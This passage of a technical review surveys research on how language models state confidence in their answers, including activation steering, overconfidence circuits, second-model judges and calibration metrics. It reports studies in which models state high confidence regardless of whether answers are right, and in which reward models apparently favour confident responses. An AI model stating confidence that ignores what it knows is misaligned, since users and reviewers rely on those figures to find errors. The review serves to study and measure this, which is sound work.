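| Number, four guesses | 0.069 | 0.105 | 0.231 |
| Words, survey values | 0.179 | 0.071 | 0.376 |
| Words, values from accuracy | 0.077 | 0.019 | 0.047 |

Asking for four guesses and keeping the one with the highest probability reduced calibration error considerably on science and TruthfulQA. The idea comes from psychology, where people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives first. This variant suits short factual answers, since users are unlikely to want four versions of a long report. It helped calibration more than ranking. Tian and colleagues' measure of how accuracy improves as one discards the least confident answers rose slightly on trivia, stayed the same on science and fell on TruthfulQA.

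Confidence words had the lowest errors on science and TruthfulQA when each word's probability was set from the accuracy of the answers given with it. This comparison favours words because the conversion used questions with known answers, and numbers can benefit from the same kind of correction. Words did worse on the ranking measure than a number with one guess on all three sets of questions, whichever conversion the researchers used.

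Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared asking for a percentage with asking for one of seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", which were assigned evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. Calibration error was lower with the phrases for five of the six open models. However, the models rated all four options for each question, three of which are always wrong, so any format that produces lower numbers has an advantage. A percentage is also easier to use with a threshold, because seven phrases produce even more ties than percentages do.

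Reasoning before answering did little to improve GPT-3.5's calibration in Tian and colleagues' tests. When the model rated its answer in a second message, its calibration error on trivia was 0.110 with reasoning and 0.131 without. The error was 0.068 when it gave the answer and the number in one reply. Many newer open models write long chains of reasoning by default, so this result may not apply to them. Reasoning also adds many more tokens than the number itself, which removes much of the method's advantage in compute if the model would not have reasoned anyway.

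### Whose answer the model rates

Chat models receive text in a format that marks which parts come from the user and which from the model. If a program asks the model for its confidence in the same conversation, its earlier answer is marked as the model's own. The program could instead put that answer in the user's message.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested both on MMLU with six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The models stated a higher confidence when the same answer appeared as their own. The difference averaged 18 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3-30B. Calibration error was also higher, by 0.18 on average. In tests without answer options, the stated percentages were again higher, by an average of 10 points on GSM8K and 8 on TruthfulQA.

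The study calls this an "ownership bias". In the multiple-choice test, however, the program inserted each of the four options as the model's answer, so the model had not chosen most of them. The prompts also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The experiment therefore shows that how an answer is presented affects the number, but it doesn't separate the effect of the chat format from that of the wording.

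Presenting the answer as the user's is easy to try, and OpenHalDet's second query already does it by putting the proposed answer in the user's message without saying who wrote it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report better calibration as the main benefit, but an overconfident model can become better calibrated just by giving lower numbers. If every confidence fell by 18 points, the order of the answers would stay the same, so staff with time to check 50 answers would check the same 50.

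Kim and Kang asked a related question without telling the model who had written the answer. They inserted an answer after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. On average, the model gave a correct answer a probability only 0.056 higher than it gave a plausible wrong answer another model had given to the same question. It gave both answers the same probability in 46% of the pairs and gave the wrong answer a higher one in 22%.

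When a model had answered wrongly, it assigned its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. The model had no information about who wrote either answer, so its own could simply have been more plausible to it. Hiding an answer's author won't help much if the answer is still plausible to the model.

The models' confidence in a correct answer also depended on how the answer was written. The trivia set lists several accepted forms of each answer, and confidence was 0.114 higher for the standard form than for the first listed alternative. An application that shortens or reformats answers should therefore have the model rate the exact text that users will see.

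### A finer reading from the number tokens

When a model writes "90", it may have been almost certain to write 90, or it may have been nearly as likely to write 50. The text is the same in both cases. An open model makes the difference visible, because a program can read the probability of every number the model might have written. It can then calculate a weighted mean:

mean confidence = sum of (number × its probability) ÷ sum of the probabilities

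The division leaves out any probability that the model assigned to text other than a number. Here is an example with invented figures for two answers:

| Number | Probability for answer A | Probability for answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 90 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 70 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

If the software always picks the most likely number, the model writes 90 for both answers, so both get an error probability of 0.10. The weighted mean for answer A is 0.30 × 95 + 0.55 × 90 + 0.10 × 70 + 0.05 × 50 = 87.5. For answer B it is 77.5. This gives error probabilities of 0.125 for A and 0.225 for B, so staff would check B first.

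The calculation depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. Llama 3 has a single token for every number of up to three digits, so a program can read the probabilities of 90 and 95 directly. Qwen and Gemma models write one digit at a time, so the probability of 95 is the probability of "9" multiplied by the probability of "5" after it, and the program must check what follows "10" to tell 10 from 100. A scale from 0 to 9 avoids this problem, and the mean can still fall between whole numbers.

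The weighted mean breaks most ties, but the new order is useful only if answers with lower means are wrong more often. The bias towards round numbers also remains. More than 90% of the probability is on multiples of five, so the mean is mostly a blend of those values.

P(True), the probability of the word "True", amounts to a weighted mean with only two values, 1 for "True" and 0 for "False". For all six open models in the chat format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a lower calibration error with P(True) than with a written percentage. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error was 0.23 with P(True) and 0.51 with a written percentage. These figures come from the test in which three of the four rated options are wrong, so they exaggerate the errors that a user would normally see. Still, reading the probabilities seems worth the small extra effort on an open model.

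### A second model as the judge

A program can also ask a different model for the probability that an answer is wrong. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt for this, called a "blind judge". OpenAI's GPT-4.1 receives a question and another model's answer, but no reference answer or source document. The prompt lists signs of hallucination to look for, such as suspiciously specific details, contradictions of well-known facts and inconsistencies within the answer. GPT-4.1 returns three fields: "hallucination_probability", "confidence" and "reasoning".

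The first field is already a probability of error, so the program shouldn't subtract it from 1. The second is the judge's confidence in its own verdict. A parser that searches for the word "confidence", as the one in OpenHalDet does, would pick the wrong field. If the judge gave a hallucination probability of 0.9 with a confidence of 0.8, that parser would subtract 0.8 from 1 and produce an error score of 0.2 instead of 0.9. The judge writes the probability before the reasoning, so the reasoning can explain the number but can't affect it.

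A second model has its own knowledge, so it may catch a mistake that the first model would repeat when rating itself, but it can also be wrong about facts that the first model gets right. Pawar and colleagues use the blind judge for labelling and do not include it among the 13 detection methods they compare, so their results don't show how well it would work as a detector.

An on-premise system can give the same prompt to a second local model or to the model that wrote the answer. Using the model that wrote the answer amounts to asking it for a probability in a second query, with a more detailed list of what to look for.

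## How a model arrives at the number it states

When a model gives its answer a 90% chance of being right, the number could come from an internal assessment of the answer, or it could be the kind of number that usually follows such a request. Researchers can investigate this in open-weight models because they can read and change the activations. Experiments show that models form an internal assessment that influences the number. But the number often predicts poorly whether the answer is correct, even when the activations contain better information.

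### When the assessment takes place

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests two hypotheses about when a model assesses its answer. The "just-in-time" hypothesis is that the model does so only when a prompt asks for its confidence, by going back over the question and the answer. The "cached retrieval" hypothesis is that the model assesses the answer as it finishes writing it, stores the result in its activations, and retrieves it if asked for its confidence.

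The order in which a model processes text makes it possible to test whether it forms its confidence before or after reading the request for it. A model consists of a stack of layers, and each token has its own activations at every layer. A mechanism called attention lets a token take in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. The main prompt in the study contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions for choosing one of ten confidence phrases and, finally, "Confidence:". The line break comes before the instructions, so its activations can't depend on them. If those activations contain a confidence signal, the model formed it before reading the request.

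Most of the experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, on trivia questions. Gemma answered 77% of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, so it carried some information about which answers were wrong.

The researchers first looked for places where changing the activations, a technique called steering, would change the stated confidence. They averaged the activations for 25 answers with very high stated confidence and subtracted the average for 25 answers with very low confidence. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference couldn't come from whether the answers were right or wrong. Adding this difference to the activations at the line break raised the confidence Gemma then stated, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, but mainly in layers 30 to 35, which is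 consistent with a signal that forms at the line break and reaches the colon in later layers. Steering the token immediately after the line break had no effect.

In a second experiment, called patching, the researchers replaced the input for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activations at a single token and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.

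The researchers swapped the line break's activations between questions to test whether the line break holds only the content of the answer, from which the model computes its confidence later. Gemma's confidence fell when a high-confidence question received activations from a low-confidence one, and it rose after the reverse swap, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence didn't produce these shifts.

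Finally, they blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Preventing the final colon from drawing on the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of cases, no more than a control block did. This is strong evidence against the just-in-time hypothesis. Preventing the colon from drawing on the line break changed the digit in about 21% of cases. With the longer prompt, this second block had no effect, perhaps because the signal still reached the colon through the hundred or so tokens of instructions. However, blocking every later token from drawing on the line break changed the response in 20% of cases.

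The line break is therefore one place where Gemma stores its assessment, but probably not the only one. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism but do not rule out others. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in the reasoning model Magistral Small, except that disrupting the line break in Magistral did not change its stated confidence, apparently because its written reasoning also contained the signal.

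These experiments differ slightly from normal use because the prompt began by telling the model that it would see a question and an answer it had given before, which hints that an evaluation may follow. The experiments don't show whether the model forms an equally strong signal without that hint.

### More than token probability, but not more accurate

The stored signal contains more than the answer's token probability. Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of the token probabilities, including the average and the lowest value, together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering the activations just before the answer's first token, which determine that token's probabilities, had no effect on confidence.

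The researchers conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the 38% refers to variation in the stated confidence, not in correctness. The average token probability, corrected for length, had an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 for the stated confidence. So the extra information in the signal didn't make the stated confidence better than token probability at detecting errors, and some of that information may be unrelated to correctness.

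### Confidence that barely depends on the answer

If a model assesses its answer, its confidence should change when the answer does. *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) tested this with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each trivia question, the researchers collected up to 30 answers from the model, inserted each one into the prompt and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the possible confidence ratings. They compared these probabilities for every pair of answers to the same question. The probabilities were nearly identical for most pairs but differed considerably for a minority.

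When meaningless padding tokens replaced the answer, Llama 3.1 8B on trivia and Mistral 7B on logic questions still gave mostly high ratings. Ratings like these do little to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56 across three models and three sets of questions. Telling the models to consider their answer before rating it raised the AUROC on trivia by at most 0.035.

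Seo and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same trivia question, so that the right answer would get a high rating and the wrong one a low rating. One to two thousand examples were enough to produce these changes:

| Model | Calibration error, trivia | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.169 → 0.104 | 0.562 → 0.770 | 0.508 → 0.692 |
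| Mistral 7B | 0.328 → 0.145 | 0.516 → 0.747 | 0.515 → 0.627 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.219 → 0.062 | 0.527 → 0.774 | 0.501 → 0.659 |

After this training, confidence dropped when padding replaced the answer. Seo and colleagues take this as evidence that ignoring the answer was a main cause of the overconfidence. The training did make confidence depend more on the answer, but it also taught the models which answers were right, so the improvement alone doesn't show what caused the overconfidence.

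### Components that push the number up

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence in wrong answers. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and measured how the model's preference for high numbers over low numbers changed. They then used the cases where this preference fell sharply to estimate which connections inside the model were responsible.

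Removing 3,000 connections from each network, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated between 74% and 79% of the preference for high numbers on two sets of factual questions. The most important components were mainly in the middle and later layers, and most were the same across question sets.

This circuit doesn't seem to detect whether an answer is true. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", but the correct answer is "politician". When the researchers replaced such wrong answers with the correct ones, the model's preference for high numbers fell by 8.5 on their scale. It fell by 7.7 when they used another plausible but wrong answer ("priest") and by 8.7 when they used an unrelated phrase ("board game"). Replacing the model's own answer lowered its confidence, whether or not the new answer was correct.

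These cases aren't typical, because the researchers chose them for the drop in confidence that followed the correct answer. In cases where the correct answer raised confidence, they found a different circuit that shared none of its ten main components with the first. The study shows that the models contain a mechanism that raises confidence regardless of truth, but correctness may still affect the number.

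Zhao and colleagues then weakened the overconfidence signal in the ten main components while the model was choosing its number. The table shows the calibration error before and after, at the best of the strengths they tried:

| Model | PopQA | NQOpen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.551 → 0.103 | 0.281 → 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.570 → 0.020 | 0.507 → 0.088 | 0.171 → 0.074 |

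The models were badly overconfident on PopQA and NQOpen, two sets of short factual questions, so simply stating lower confidence would improve their calibration. The study doesn't report AUROC. For Llama on PopQA, raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, which suggests that stronger steering can remove useful information.

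Platt scaling is a simpler way to get well-calibrated numbers. It fits a curve to labelled answers without changing the model, and it had the lower calibration error in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report. Their experiment is mainly useful for showing where the inflated numbers come from.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

The activations for a token are a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A property such as high confidence may correspond to a direction in that space. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for directions that track how likely a model is to be right and the confidence it states. They used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

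Researchers had each model attempt every question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct attempts from the activations at the end of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with the actual share at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when a different prompt told it to rate its chance of success without solving the problem.

The two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Nearly perpendicular directions are common in a space with so many dimensions, so the researchers also removed from the activations the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence. The activations still predicted accuracy 72% to 96% as well as before, depending on the layer. Qwen2.5-7B's activations therefore contained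 usable information about its chance of success that its stated confidence mostly did not reflect.

The separation may not be complete. When Miao and Ungar calculated the directions by comparing average activations for high and low values, the similarity reached 0.26. It fell to −0.63 when the prompt told the model to rate its confidence before solving the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the model gives that rating before it starts reasoning. The result is a reason to avoid that order, and it doesn't show that reasoning worsens a rating given afterwards.

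They used the two signals to correct the stated confidence in four steps:

1. The first probe estimates the model's chance of answering the question correctly.
2. A table built from other questions shows how much steering usually produces that level of stated confidence.
3. The program steers the model by that amount while it writes its confidence.
4. It repeats this 50 times and takes the average.

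On a set of maths problems, the calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These figures compare the average stated confidence with accuracy over 50 attempts, so they don't measure how well the method rates a single answer. In practice, an organisation that has trained the probe could use its estimate directly instead of steering the model 50 times to write roughly the same number.

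*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between stated confidence and accuracy in models without special training. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.73, but a probe produced those confidence estimates, so the gain comes from the change of method as well as the training.

### Whether the findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues trace the stated confidence to an assessment that the model forms and stores before it is asked for one, and that assessment can be poor. The stored assessment could also be reasonable, and later components could push the number up as the model writes it. That would fit the circuits Zhao and colleagues found, but neither group looked for both mechanisms in the same model.

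Miao and Ungar's results, by contrast, come from models that rated their confidence before answering, so there was no answer to assess and no line break after it in which to store an assessment. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before and after reasoning as two separate quantities. Before answering, the model can estimate only its chance of solving the problem. A hallucination warning needs an estimate of whether the particular answer is right, which the model can make once it has answered.

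The studies disagree about how much a model's stated confidence depends on its answer. Gemma 3 27B dropped to its lowest confidence category when Kumaran and colleagues disrupted the answer, whereas the smaller models in the *ADVICE* experiments stayed confident when padding replaced it. The studies used different models and hid the answer in different ways, and Kumaran and colleagues ran this test only on high-confidence answers.

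Model size probably isn't the whole explanation, since Kumaran and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 7B and measured an AUROC of 0.65. The prompt may matter too. Kumaran and colleagues offered ten phrases, each with a range of probabilities, while Seo and colleagues asked for a letter or a digit with little explanation. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage. If a model nearly always states the same high confidence, that confidence will appear unrelated to its answer, whatever its activations contain.

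Kim and Kang found that a model's stated confidence also depends on how the answer is written, so a change in confidence from one answer to another doesn't necessarily mean the model recognises which is correct.

An organisation can repeat the simplest of these tests on its own model, without access to activations, by replacing a sample of answers with plausible wrong ones, or removing them, and asking for the confidence again. If the numbers hardly change, they are of little use for identifying wrong answers.

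### Hedging in words

Models also express doubt through phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single direction in the activations largely controls this hedging. The researchers studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of short factual questions. To find this direction, they had a larger model score how much doubt each answer expressed, then subtracted the average activations for questions with confident answers from the average for questions with doubtful ones. Adding the direction made the models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction calculated from one set of questions also worked on the others.

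The experiments found a similar mismatch between the uncertainty a model expresses and other signs of uncertainty. The model gave some wrong answers without hedging, even though its answers differed in meaning when it tried the question several times. The experiments did not involve numerical confidence, so they don't show that the same direction controls a stated probability.

Ji and colleagues combined hedging with this disagreement among samples to detect hallucinations. The combination had a higher AUROC than disagreement alone in all nine pairings of model and question set:

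| Model and questions | Disagreement | Hedging | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| Mistral 7B, NQOpen | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

The gain was small on TriviaQA and largest for Qwen on PopQA, where hedging alone did just as well. Part of the gain probably comes from refusals. Qwen refused 37% of the PopQA questions. The test counted a refusal as "not a hallucination", and refusals express a lot of doubt, so a detector could score well just by recognising them, which a user can do without a detector.

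The researchers also made models hedge more when their samples disagreed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of questions with a confident wrong answer fell from 32% to 22% on average. Much of this improvement came from declining to answer, since refusals rose from 19% to 28%. Correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

### Training incentives for high numbers

The experiments on activations show how a model produces inflated confidence, but they don't explain why it learned to do so. One proposed cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's preferences to score responses, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), cited by Zhao and colleagues, argues that reward models favour confident responses regardless of their quality. If "Confidence: 95%" earns a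 higher score than "Confidence: 60%" whether the answer is right or wrong, the language model will learn to write 95% in both cases.

The grading problem that Kalai and colleagues describe explains overconfident numbers less directly. Training a model to do well on tests that reward guessing discourages expressions of doubt. But most of these tests don't require a confidence number, so a model could guess every answer, give each guess a well-calibrated probability of 0.3 and lose no points. The grading therefore better explains why models answer when they should abstain than why they then state 95% confidence. The habit of leaving out doubt might carry over to the number, but that is a further assumption.

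A reward can instead be highest on average when the model states its real chance of being right. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. If the model's real chance of being right is a, the average reward is 2ap − p², which is highest when p equals a. With a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 0.6 gets an average reward of 0.36, and one that states 0.95 gets about 0.24.

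According to the study, training with this reward mainly changed how the later layers turned an existing signal into a number. This agrees with Miao and Ungar's view that models contain the relevant information but do not express it.

Post-training can't be the only cause of the problem. Miao and Ungar found the separate directions for accuracy and confidence in a base model, which had only been pretrained. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the confidence a writer expressed, and the writer's chance of being right may be very different from the model's. Post-training could then raise numbers that were already unreliable. Zhao and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models, and they suggest repeating their analysis on one model before and after each stage of post-training to find out when the circuits appear.

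## How calibration and detection are measured

Testing stated probabilities requires, for each response, the stated probability of error, q, and a label, y, which is 1 if the response is wrong and 0 if it is right. Most studies report expected calibration error (ECE), a measure of calibration, or AUROC, a measure of discrimination. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination.

The following example shows how they differ. A model answers 100 questions, gets 30 wrong and states only three different probabilities:

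| Stated q | Responses | Wrong | Right | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 12 | 48 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 25 | 8 | 17 | 32% |
| 0.40 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 67% |

The model is overconfident at every level, but responses with a higher q are wrong more often.

### Three formulas

To calculate ECE, the evaluator sorts the responses into groups with similar q, called bins, and averages the gaps between stated and observed rates:

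ECE = sum over bins of (responses in bin ÷ all responses) × |observed error rate − average q|

With one bin for each stated value, this gives 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.22 + 0.15 × 0.267 = 0.185. The stated probabilities differ from the observed rates by 18.5 percentage points on average.

The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier score = sum of (q − y)² ÷ number of responses

A wrong response with a q of 0.05 adds 0.95² = 0.9025 to the sum, and a right one adds 0.0025. The three groups add 10.95, 6.65 and 4.40, so the score is 22.0 ÷ 100 = 0.220. The 20 wrong responses with a q of 0.05 or 0.10 account for 79% of the total.

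AUROC compares every wrong response with every right one:

AUROC = (pairs where the wrong response has the higher q + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

There are 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs. The wrong response has the higher q in 1,034 of them, and 762 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,034 + 381) ÷ 2,100 = 0.67.

### Why a useful ranking can lose to a constant

A model that stated 0.30 for every response would do better on two of the three measures:

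| | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the example | 0.185 | 0.220 | 0.67 |
| Always q = 0.30 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

The model is still more useful to staff. If they check the 15 responses with a q of 0.40, they find 10 errors, whereas 15 randomly chosen responses would contain 4.5 errors on average.

AUROC depends only on how the stated probabilities rank the responses. If the model had stated 0.20, 0.32 and 0.67 instead of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, its AUROC would be the same but its ECE would be almost zero. Recalibration can therefore help a model like this one.

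The Brier score can be split into parts that show why the constant wins. If e is the overall error rate and each bin contains a single stated value, then:

Brier score = e(1 − e) + miscalibration − separation

The first term is the score of a constant equal to the overall error rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between q and the observed error rate in each bin, here 0.036. Separation is the average squared gap between each bin's error rate and the overall rate, here 0.026. The model's understatement of its errors therefore raises its score by more than its separation of right responses from wrong ones lowers it.

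*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found a similar contrast between real detectors when it tested six of them on 600 responses from four open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups, was the best calibrated. Its ECE was 0.083, but its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. Self-evaluation, in which the model rated its own claims from 1 to 10, had the highest AUROC (0.688) but an ECE of 0.390. The models got about 56.5% of the questions wrong, so giving every answer a score of 0.565 would have produced an ECE of about zero and an AUROC of 0.5, close to the results for semantic entropy.

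Even the AUROC of 0.527 is generous, because Cherif reversed the scores after finding that semantic entropy tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Without the reversal, the AUROC would have been 0.473. Cherif based the decision to reverse the scores on the same responses used to calculate the AUROC, so the reversal would need to be tested on new questions.

### Why the Brier score rewards accurate probabilities

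Suppose a response has a real chance e of being wrong, and the model states q. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the response is wrong and q² if it is right, so the expected loss is:

e(1 − q)² + (1 − e)q² = (q − e)² + e(1 − e)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − e)² is zero only when q equals e, so stating the real chance of error gives the lowest expected loss. Measures with this property are called proper scoring rules. For a response with a 30% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 0.210 if the model states 0.30 and 0.2725 if it states 0.05.

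Squaring the difference between q and y is essential. With the absolute difference, the expected loss would be e + (1 − 2e)q, which is lowest at q = 0 whenever e is below one half. A model would then minimize its expected loss by stating a zero chance of error for every response that is more likely right than wrong.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, and the constant of 0.30 brings it to zero.

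A drawback of the Brier score is that it also depends on how often the model is right. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 closed models and one human volunteer on 200 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right and had a Brier score of 0.103. The volunteer got only 70.5% right but had almost the same score, 0.105. If each had given their overall error rate as the probability of being wrong on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Compared with those baselines, the volunteer's actual probabilities lowered the score by half and Gemini's lowered it by 28%.

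The study itself uses a more lenient baseline of 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence. Five of the 15 models scored worse.

### The choice of bins

Most studies use ten bins of equal width. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that a wide bin can hide calibration errors in opposite directions. Suppose a model states 0.02 for 50 responses, of which five are wrong, and 0.08 for another 50, all of which are right. A single bin from 0 to 0.1 has an average q of 0.05 and an error rate of 5%, so ECE is zero. If the two groups are in separate bins, ECE is 0.08. In the earlier 100-response example, merging bins doesn't change ECE because the model understates its error rate in all three.

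Dai and Wang calculated ECE in several ways from the same replies by Llama 4 Maverick to MMLU questions:

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| 10 of equal width | 0.115 |
| 15 of equal width | 0.132 |
| 20 of equal width | 0.145 |
| 10 with equal numbers of responses | 0.078 |

The highest figure is almost twice the lowest, so ECEs from two studies aren't comparable unless both used the same bins. Comparisons within a study are safer. Dai and Wang ranked three response scales by ECE and got the same order with 10, 15 and 20 bins. Kim and Kang also tried other ways of estimating ECE, which changed the average difference between stated confidence and token probability by at most 0.027.

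Using one bin per stated value avoids the choice of boundaries but leaves rare values in very small bins. Chance alone creates gaps in small bins, and because ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, these gaps add to the error instead of cancelling out. If a model outputs 0.20 for ten responses and each really has a 20% chance of being wrong, the average gap is still about 0.10. With 1,000 responses, it is about 0.01. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that a squared version of binned ECE has a bias of this kind, which becomes negligible if the number of responses grows faster than the number of bins. An organisation that has labelled only 100 responses therefore can't conclude much from a small ECE or a small difference between two models.

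### Few distinct values

In the 100-response example, 36% of the pairs are ties. Giving each tie half credit, the standard choice, produces an AUROC of 0.67 and equals the average result of breaking ties at random. Software that gave ties no credit would report 0.49, and software that gave them full credit would report 0.86.

Ties cause more trouble for another common measure, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The curve shows how accuracy rises as a system rejects its least confident answers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to classify texts and state its confidence. On a set of film reviews, the model used only eight different confidence values, and gave 95% in more than half of its replies. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%. Reaching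 98% meant rejecting at least 39.7%, because that was the next available threshold.

To calculate the area, researchers have to decide what happens between two thresholds. Some draw a straight line, and others keep the accuracy constant until the next threshold. The choice changed the ranking of the methods, here averaged over four sets of texts:

| Method | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
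|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (best of five) | 0.683 (worst) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Part of the inflation probably comes from the convention of setting accuracy to 100% when a system rejects every answer. Suppose 80% of the answers share the highest confidence and three-quarters of those are right. A straight line from that point to full rejection rises from 75% to 100%, even though no threshold can split the tied group and rejecting some of it at random wouldn't raise accuracy. Token probabilities have almost no ties, so the two calculations agree for them.

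Merdjanovska and colleagues also calculated a weighted average of the digits the model might have written, like the weighted mean described earlier. This produced at least 630 distinct values on each set of texts. With these values, the system had to reject only 28.1% of the answers on the film reviews to reach 98% accuracy.

### Replies without a readable number

Like Kim and Kang, Dai and Wang exclude replies that don't follow the requested format. Dropping these replies makes a model look better if most of them are wrong. Suppose the model in the example had answered ten more questions without giving a number for any of them, and got eight wrong. The published error rate would remain 30%, but the real one would be 38 out of 110, or 35%. None of the eight extra errors would count against the detector.

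ffrench-Constant and colleagues avoid this by replacing each refusal or unreadable reply with a random answer and a confidence of 25%. On average, such a reply has a squared error of 0.1875. This isn't neutral either, because a model with a Brier score above 0.1875 would improve it by refusing more often. Many of the refusals in the study also had nothing to do with uncertainty. Some models declined to quote from well-known books for copyright reasons.

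No single value is right for every purpose when replacing an unreadable probability, so a study should at least report how many replies were unreadable and how many of the corresponding answers were wrong. If a deployed system sends unreadable replies to a person, the test should count them as flagged.

### Who decides which answers are wrong

Even short factual answers can be hard to grade. Kim and Kang normally counted an answer as right if it matched a reference answer or if one contained the other, so "York" would pass for "New York". Requiring an exact match lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 15 combinations of model and question set. The models' average stated confidence was already above their accuracy in all 15, so the stricter rule made them look more overconfident. It changed the difference in AUROC between stated confidence and token probability by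 only about 0.03.

Many studies of hallucination detection have used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer and a reference share in the same order. An answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is the city of Paris" scores 0.2 and is labeled a hallucination because it is long. Any detector that gives long answers a higher error score will therefore seem to work.

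*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced these labels with judgments from GPT-4o-mini. On a set of search questions answered by Mistral 7B, the AUROC of a detector based on token probabilities fell from 0.852 to 0.584. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC hardly changed on the same questions (0.709 to 0.700) and rose on trivia questions (0.733 to 0.789). Poor labels can therefore make a detector look better or worse than it is.

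Grading models make mistakes too. In the same study, three people checked 200 of the Mistral answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and the grading model disagreed. The human graders agreed with 74% of the grading model's "wrong" labels and 40% of ROUGE-L's. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports much higher agreement, 96% to 99%, when two people each checked a grading model's labels for 400 answers. The first sample was deliberately difficult, which explains at least part of the difference. Li and colleagues also use GPT-4o-mini to produce the labels in OpenHalDet, and they give it the reference answers.

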